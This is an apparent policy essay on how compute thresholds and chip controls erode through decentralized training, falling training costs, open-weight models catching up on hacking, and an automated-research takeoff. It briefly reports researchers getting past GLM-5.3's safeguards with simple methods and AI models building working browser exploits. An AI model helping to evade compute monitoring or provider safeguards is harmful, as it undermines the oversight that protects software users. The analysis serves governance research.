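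Home equipment is a tiny fraction of this. Osman's machine has eight RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, and runs about 15 agents in parallel on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same cards once held a single copy of Llama 2, an older and weaker model. Fifteen agents could be enough to help one person with a dangerous project, but they couldn't replace the research staff of an AI company or serve a country's economy.

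Controls on chip supply therefore still limit how much AI labor a group can use, even after they stop limiting which models it can run. This limit also weakens, but more slowly than the headline price trend implies. Suppose a group with fixed hardware benefits only from better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a job by 3× a year. A job that keeps 1,000 GPUs busy today would then need about 110 in two years and 12 in four.

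## Can one training run be spread over many small sites?

Training a strong model from scratch still takes hundreds or thousands of GPU-months, and rules based on cluster size assume that a developer must assemble the chips in one place. But since 2023, researchers have trained single models across distant sites connected by ordinary internet links. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, but that is already close to the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

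### Why training usually needs chips close together

Large training runs usually rely on data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes different text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical, before moving on to the next batch.

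The exchange takes place at every step, so it needs very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes between servers in a data center. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, or less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. The time a run spends on communication is roughly

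T = (S / H) × 2Pb / B

Here S is the number of training steps, H the number of steps between exchanges, P the number of parameters, b the number of bits sent per parameter and B the speed of the link in bits per second. The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. In ordinary training, sites exchange data after every step, so H is 1. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this formula to a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, 32 bits sent per parameter and about 235,000 steps. At 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take 8 days and the whole run more than 5,000 years.

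Every group also has to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop them all. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that most distributed training now builds on. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
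3. Each site sends the accumulated change in its parameters.
4. An outer optimizer averages the changes and updates the shared model.
5. Every site receives the new shared model, and the next round begins.

With M sites, the update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

v′ = μv + Δ

θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′)

θ is a parameter's value at the start of the round, θₘ its value at site m after H steps, and Δ the average change. The momentum v carries over part of the earlier changes, μ sets how much, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites end the first round with 0.96, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.92. The average change is 0.05. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the shared value moves to 0.924, further than the plain average of 0.95. Douillard and colleagues found that this use of momentum worked much better than simple averaging.

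If sites exchange updates every 500 steps (H = 500), the DeepSeek-V3 example needs only 470 exchanges, and the communication time falls from over 5,000 years to about 11. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 reduces this to 16 months, and also using a one-gigabit-per-second link reduces it to one month. These figures assume that 500 local steps would work for such a large model, but the biggest runs so far have exchanged updates every 30 to 100 steps.

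The original DiLoCo experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. With eight sites and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute and running time reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. DiLoCo's perplexity was 2.9% higher when sites communicated every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

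Later versions reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters one fragment at a time while training continues, which also lowers the peak load on the network. But the sites still have to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. A site that fails misses some rounds and catches up later. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* goes further by letting the sites' copies of the model match only approximately, though its tests stop at about a billion parameters.

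All these methods require each site to hold a full copy of the model. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 134 H100s at every site. Avraham and colleagues avoid this by giving each participant only a few of the model's layers. The participants pass intermediate results from one layer to the next, compressed about a hundredfold, so a single gaming card can contribute.

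### How much efficiency is lost

The loss depends on the number of sites and the size of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same amount of text. With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's error was 3.9% higher at 35 million parameters but 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, its error at 2.4 billion parameters was slightly lower than that of ordinary training. Charles and colleagues predicted that this advantage would continue in larger models, and it did in runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

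A small difference in error can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If the same penalty applied to each further eightfold increase, the extra compute needed for n sites would be

1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

This gives about 2.5× for 100 sites and 6× for 10,000. The estimate may be too pessimistic for large models. At 2.4 billion parameters, the 1.1% gap corresponds to only about 1.25× in compute, judging by how much ordinary training improved between 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters. But nobody has published a test with close to 10,000 full copies.

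In Google's newer results, spreading training over eight sites caused almost no loss in performance. The method, Decoupled DiLoCo, matched ordinary training for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for ordinary training. In simulations with eight data centers, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

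Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data center, so distance added almost no delay. It was also more than ten times as fast as ordinary training over the same links, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would arrange faster links in advance.

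### The largest runs so far

Independent groups have trained larger models across the internet. The table includes Grok 4 for comparison. Compute for the other models is estimated as C ≈ 6 × P × D.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (GPU-months) | Sites | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 60 | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time |
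| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 290 | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 480 | Up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 26 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power |
| Grok 4 (2025) | – | 500,000 | – | – |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the internet runs. Each site trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. It sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each one's value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Since the sites exchanged updates only every 30 steps, traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent full updates at every step. Each site kept the changes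 it hadn't sent and added them to later updates, so little information was lost.

The share of time spent computing doesn't show how much the model learned from that computation. On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for K2, a model of similar size that another group trained in an ordinary data center with slightly more compute. K2 did better on some other tests. Covenant-72B may also have had better training data, which could hide any harm done by distributed training. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

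These projects' training recipes are also well behind the best ones. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 74% for gpt-oss-20b, which took less compute to train. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers. Still, a group that can connect twenty sites doesn't necessarily know how to train a strong model with them.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to help train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025) cite benchmark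 results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether the distributed method caused this.

### How far behind the frontier they are

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with about 5× for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is roughly 5× a year, about the same as frontier runs, so the gap wouldn't close. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but Epoch AI also doubts that internet projects will catch up this decade.

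Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful about the supply of chips than about bandwidth. The largest example of pooled computing is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research. At its peak rate, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 20,000 GPU-months, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that raw operations on such machines don't translate directly into AI training. Even if they did, one large data center could do far more. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month.

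### What dispersal changes for governance

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of spreading out a training run that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Companies do this mainly because the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, and few places can supply much more. A government can still identify the company and its data centers. In decentralized training, many owners contribute chips and no central organization controls the run, so a government has no obvious party to regulate or order to stop.

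Splitting a run doesn't reduce its FLOP count, so a model above a legal threshold stays above it. But a government may no longer notice the run, because each data center operator or cloud company sees only the part on its own machines. Kryś and colleagues argue that companies would need to share information to recognize the whole run. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised the same problem in 2024 for proposed American rules that would have made data centers verify the identity of large customers.

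The problem is greater for a treaty that exempts small clusters. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model on unmonitored hardware, and suggests that governments might have to limit the memory or size of exempt clusters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry even about sites with 5,000 chips, because several such sites could together do a large run. They would have inspectors track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centers.

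A training run spread over many sites still needs all its chips, electricity and money. Kryś and colleagues make this point themselves, and expect export controls to remain relevant. The leading companies can also adopt any method that works, and they have far more hardware to use it on. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 8,300 H100s for a year, wherever they are. In groups of 16, that means about 520 sites with no loss of efficiency, or 2,400 with Epoch AI's rough estimate of the efficiency penalty. The penalty would also raise the cost of renting the chips from about $130 million to $600 million.

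Today's decentralized projects also have central points that a government could act on. The company Pluralis ran the single program that admitted participants to the Pluralis-8B run, and Covenant-72B's sites exchanged updates through a commercial cloud service. Both projects recruited openly, which a secret project couldn't do, so their success is weak evidence about how many chips a secret project could assemble.

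This reply is much less reassuring at low thresholds. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training, takes only 83 H100s for a year, or six to eight groups of 16. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in two years. A developer could then train it on a single cluster of 83 H100s, which the treaty would monitor, or spread the run over a handful of exempt sites. Without the efficiency gains, spreading the run would still require thousands of chips.

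## How long do dangerous capabilities stay with the leading developers?

The company that first builds a dangerous capability has usually built something stronger by the time a developer with 83 H100s can train what once took thousands of chips. Governments can use the time in between to prepare. For hacking skills in 2026, they had about five months. That period ended because a well-funded company published its model, while small groups still couldn't train one themselves.

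### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what falling costs do to developers of different sizes. They treat a model's performance p as a function of i, the money invested in training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations a sum of money buys, which rises as chips get cheaper. The function f_a gives the performance those operations produce, which rises as algorithms improve. Together they determine how much performance an investment buys, provided the developer has enough data. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

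Such improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields more performance, so developers who were already ahead get further. Falling compute requirements can therefore spread a capability widely without reducing the leaders' advantage.

In a summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the critical period as the time between when a leading developer first achieves a capability and when it spreads to many groups with fewer resources. Governments and companies have this long to build defenses against a dangerous capability or restrict access to it.

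### Three developers with different budgets

Suppose a leading company spends $130 million on compute for a training run, a small company spends $1.3 million and a group of volunteers spends $13,000. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, they can afford 100,000, 1,000 and 10 GPU-months. The leading company has just trained the first model with some dangerous capability, and the others have to wait until they can afford it. With constant budgets, the wait in years is

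T = ln(B₁ / B₂) / ln(g × h)

B₁ is the leader's budget and B₂ is the follower's. Each year, the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of g, and the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of h. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, so h is about 1.41.

| Developer | Budget | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 10 | Wait if g = 60 |
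|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $130 million | None | None | None |
| Small company | $1.3 million | 38 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Volunteers | $13,000 | 76 months | 42 months | 25 months |

At the central guess of 10× a year, the small company gets the capability after 21 months. By then the leading company's $130 million buys as much performance as $13 billion would have bought at the start. In the paper's example with three actors, the leader has found a second, more dangerous capability by the time the middle actor reaches the first.

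The calculation assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. The compute for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's spending stays flat, the gap between their budgets widens about 3.5-fold a year. At g = 10, a capability discovered one year later would take almost six months longer to reach the follower.

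Leading developers also keep some efficiency gains to themselves, which further lengthens the critical period. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

The third assumption fails in the other direction, because any of three events can end the critical period long before a small developer could afford the training run. A company can sell access to the model through an online service, where it can still watch for misuse and cut off customers. It can also publish the weights, which gives everyone the capability at once and can't be undone. Or a rival or a foreign government might steal the weights.

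### Why leaders usually come first

Most dangerous capabilities probably require high general performance, and the developer with the largest training run normally reaches any given level of performance first. Some abilities also improve sharply over a narrow range of performance, so a company with a modest lead can be the only one with a useful version. If the worst risks come from the strongest models, a government can detect those risks early by monitoring a few large developers.

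This doesn't work for every capability. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a specialized model that predicts the structure of proteins. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, or three days on one H100. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a small laboratory could train such a tool even if no leading company had done so first. A leader can also fail to notice that a model it trained has a dangerous capability. Users, some of whom may be malicious, may then discover the capability after release.

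The first developer to reach a capability may gain little from its lead, because some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the largest developer gains almost nothing from further progress on that task, and smaller ones can catch up. Smaller developers can catch up on a dangerous capability in the same way if a fixed level of skill is enough to do the damage. The leader would still have more chips, so it could run more copies of a model for defense.

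The value of a lead also depends on whether attack is easier than defense. A company with a better model can look for software flaws and fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Defense may be harder in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Governments would then have to use the critical period to control physical inputs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, the leader may recognize this and hold back, but falling costs would later let a less careful developer build one.

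### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. The selected organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

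Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, produced working attacks on the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. As of May, Mythos Preview had fully exploited 21 of them. Only one other model on the scoreboard had exploited any, and it exploited two with the help of proprietary software.

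Another leading developer may have soon matched Anthropic's hacking capabilities. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, and Epoch AI notes that some observers consider it equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But both models were closed, so their developers could still monitor users and refuse requests.

On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for such work.

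Anthropic then compared the two models, and GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Both models failed more than 85% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods never worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in stressing this contrast. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

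### How far open-weight models trail

One comparison on one kind of task can't show how long capabilities in general stay with the leading developers. Several organizations have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models more broadly, usually by finding the earliest closed model that matches a new open-weight model's score and counting the months between their releases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed results for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a person with some technical background and the hardest requiring over ten years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before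 it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

AISI also tested models on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. The best-known simulation has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a mid-sized Claude model released seven months before it. The longer lag might reflect weaker hacking skills or a weaker ability to carry out long plans, but AISI can't tell which. AISI ran fewer of these simulations than short tasks, so the seven-month figure is less certain.

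AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These tests predate GLM-5.3, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from them whether open-weight models would match the April jump.

CAISI (2026) obtained similar results for the same model, GLM-5.2. In its July evaluation, it judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Epoch AI has estimated lags both on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and on separate tests.

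| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
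| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photos of furniture assembly | Leading models | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag in general capabilities grew slightly on Epoch AI's index, while the lag in hacking shrank in AISI's tests, so there is no clear trend across skills. All the figures apply to open-weight models of any size. Models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card trail further behind.

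Epoch AI's latest estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood 6–7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so this would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's estimate combines several kinds of hacking test, while Anthropic compared the models on building attacks. GLM-5.3 could be nearly equal to Mythos Preview in that skill and well behind it in others. For a defender worried about a particular kind of attack, the shorter lag implied by Anthropic's comparison is the relevant one.

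Tuning open-weight models to public benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. If so, these models should trail further on private tests. The lag is longer on Epoch AI's furniture test (seven months) and in CAISI's overall comparison (six months) than on the general index (four months), but these tests also measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the difference. A proper check would compare public and private questions on the same skill.

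These lags measure the time from one release to another, which differs from the critical period. A company may discover a capability in an internal model months before it releases anything, which gives it more time to warn others. The period also doesn't end for everyone when the weights are released, since people need hardware or money to run the model. AISI found that this is becoming a minor obstacle. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far.

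### Attacks on Firefox and Chrome

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or security software to detect an intruder, so success in them doesn't show that a model can compromise a well-protected target. In separate work on Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that the model could break into poorly defended systems and that future tests would need to include defenses.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on a harder target, the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for security fixes before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per version to turn that information into a working attack on the current version. It succeeded on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and its fastest success took 12 hours.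 Each attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The research cost more than $100,000 in all, but an attacker with a ready-made setup wouldn't have to spend most of that. Ament and colleagues presented the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that wasn't public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after using about $100,000 of compute. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

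Anthropic had more success with Chrome. In its tests, a lighter version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). The two results could both be right, since attacking a known flaw is much easier than finding a usable one in an up-to-date browser. They show that a single success or failure depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

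The Firefox experiment also points to a difficulty with using a head start for defense. A company with a better model can find flaws early, but attackers can learn from a published fix where a flaw is before users have the new version. Epoch AI recommends that developers keep fixes private for longer and deliver them faster. Defenders gain from the critical period only if the fixes reach users, which can take longer than finding the flaws.

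It is unclear how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6 and thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But the weights had been available for little more than a month by then. Attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used, and investigators may need much longer than a month to identify it.

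### Efficiency, scale, distillation and release

GLM-5.3 is a poor example of a small group catching up through efficiency, because Z.ai is a large company that trained a large model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, describes GLM-5.3 as a mixture-of-experts model in the 744-billion-parameter class, the same size as GLM-5.2.

Pre-training GLM-5.3 took 3.6 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3,600 to 7,200 GPU-months, if it has 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.2, and its base model was trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were trained on amounts near the low end of that range. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the run would cost about $5–10 million, not counting post-training, failed experiments or staff. The small company in the earlier example couldn't afford it, and the volunteers would need hundreds of times their budget.

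Running the finished model takes much less compute than training it. Like GLM-5.2, it needs about 400 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which means at least six H100s. Renting a server with eight would cost about $14 an hour at the same rate. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, so three H100s could hold it, though long tasks would need more memory.

General efficiency gains explain only part of how quickly Z.ai caught up. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a capability falls 2.6-fold in five months, and at 60× a year it falls 5.5-fold. If Mythos Preview took about as much training compute as GPT-5, or 100,000 GPU-months, then GLM-5.3's pre-training took 14 to 28 times less. This comparison is speculative because the figures for both models are guesses. If it is roughly right, other factors made up the difference. Z.ai may have trained more efficiently than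 Anthropic, concentrated on a narrower set of skills or done a lot of post-training. Anthropic may also have used more compute than this capability required.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came only two months earlier, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, quotes Z.ai as saying that the new model kept GLM-5.2's base and that every gain came from post-training. A regulator who looked only at pre-training compute would have seen no difference between the two models. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so other developers could have tried to make the same improvement. Whether a small group could have succeeded depends on how much compute and expertise the post-training took.

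The role of distillation is uncertain. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry didn't prove this, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. American agencies later named Z.ai among the companies they accused of large-scale distillation. Mythos Preview would have been hard to distill because Anthropic gave few organizations access. If Z.ai did distill American models, it probably used ones on general sale. Restricting one model therefore offers limited protection when customers can buy others that are nearly as good.

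Z.ai's decision to publish the weights did the most to spread the capability. If Z.ai and every other developer had kept their weights private, the volunteers would have had to wait until they could afford to train a similar model themselves. Assuming the model took about 5,000 GPU-months to train and the volunteers had enough money for 10, the cost would have had to fall 500-fold. By the formula above, that takes 28 months at 10× a year and 17 months at 60×. Once Z.ai published the weights, the volunteers could rent a server and run the model the same day.

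Z.ai's restraint alone might not have gained that much time, because other Chinese developers were close behind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out between the two GLM models, scored 32% on ExploitBench and outperformed GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. At the end of October, Ament and colleagues expected Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, within weeks. Early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

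## Could a takeoff compress years of erosion into weeks?

The lags of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models date from when people still directed most AI research. If AI systems took over that research, the compute needed for a given capability might fall much faster. A hundredfold fall, which takes two years at the central guess of 10× a year, could take weeks inside a leading company. Other developers would still have to learn the new methods to benefit.

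### A formula for the time

In a normal year, the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g. If automated researchers make progress a times as fast, each calendar year contains a years of normal progress. After t years the requirement is

C = C₀ / g^(a × t)

where C₀ is the compute the capability takes at the start. Setting C equal to some lower amount C* and solving for the time in years gives

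T = log(C₀ / C*) / (a × log g)

The table starts from 10^27 FLOP, or a million GPU-months. This is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and a plausible size for a leading training run by now. The end points, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, are the European Union's two thresholds.

| Fall in training compute | Normal yearly fall (g) | No speed-up (a = 1) | a = 10 | a = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 to 10^25 | 3× | 50 months | 5.0 months | 51 days |
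| 10^27 to 10^25 | 10× | 24 months | 2.4 months | 24 days |
| 10^27 to 10^23 | 3× | 101 months | 10 months | 102 days |
| 10^27 to 10^23 | 10× | 48 months | 4.8 months | 49 days |

The speed-ups of 10 and 30 are assumptions, and nobody has observed either one. For compute requirements to fall a hundredfold in a month, research would have to go 24 times as fast as normal if g is 10, and 50 times as fast if g is 3.

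The formula also treats *a* as constant. In a software intelligence explosion, *a* would start low and rise as the AI researchers improved, so compute requirements would fall much more slowly at first than later.

### What r measures

In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement in software strengthens the automated workforce, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The parameter r, the returns to research effort, measures which effect is stronger. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency also doubles when r = 1.

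Suppose AI systems do all the research and efficiency has just doubled, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If r is above 1, the larger workforce finds the next doubling faster than the last, even though ideas are harder to find. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

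dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here, A is software quality and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how strongly extra labor speeds up research, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, this condition is the same as r > 1.

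In the worked example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The same numbers apply to thresholds. Without acceleration, a hundredfold fall in the compute requirement would take 30 months. With acceleration, the fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP would take about 16 months, the next fall, to 10^23, would take two and a half months, and another hundredfold fall would take less than two weeks. A government that waited to see the first threshold fail would have little time to keep the lower one from failing.

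### The case for an explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the main case. It compares growth in AI software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers working on it. Efficiency has probably grown faster, which implies that r is above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all of AI research could produce far better ones within months on the same chips.

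Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run enough AI systems to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate rests on two figures. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what the paper counts as a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models.

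Some tasks may stay hard to automate, and the people doing them could slow down everything else. Davidson later studied this problem with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in a model that covers both software and chip design. According to Chan and colleagues, the four found that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle still cause an explosion. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, so these three works don't independently support one another.

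The estimates of r are weak. The values in the worked example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who had published in each subfield, and they want companies to run experiments that would test r directly.

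The λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.4, reaching ten times the starting pace takes 23 months instead of 17.

### Would the research run out of compute?

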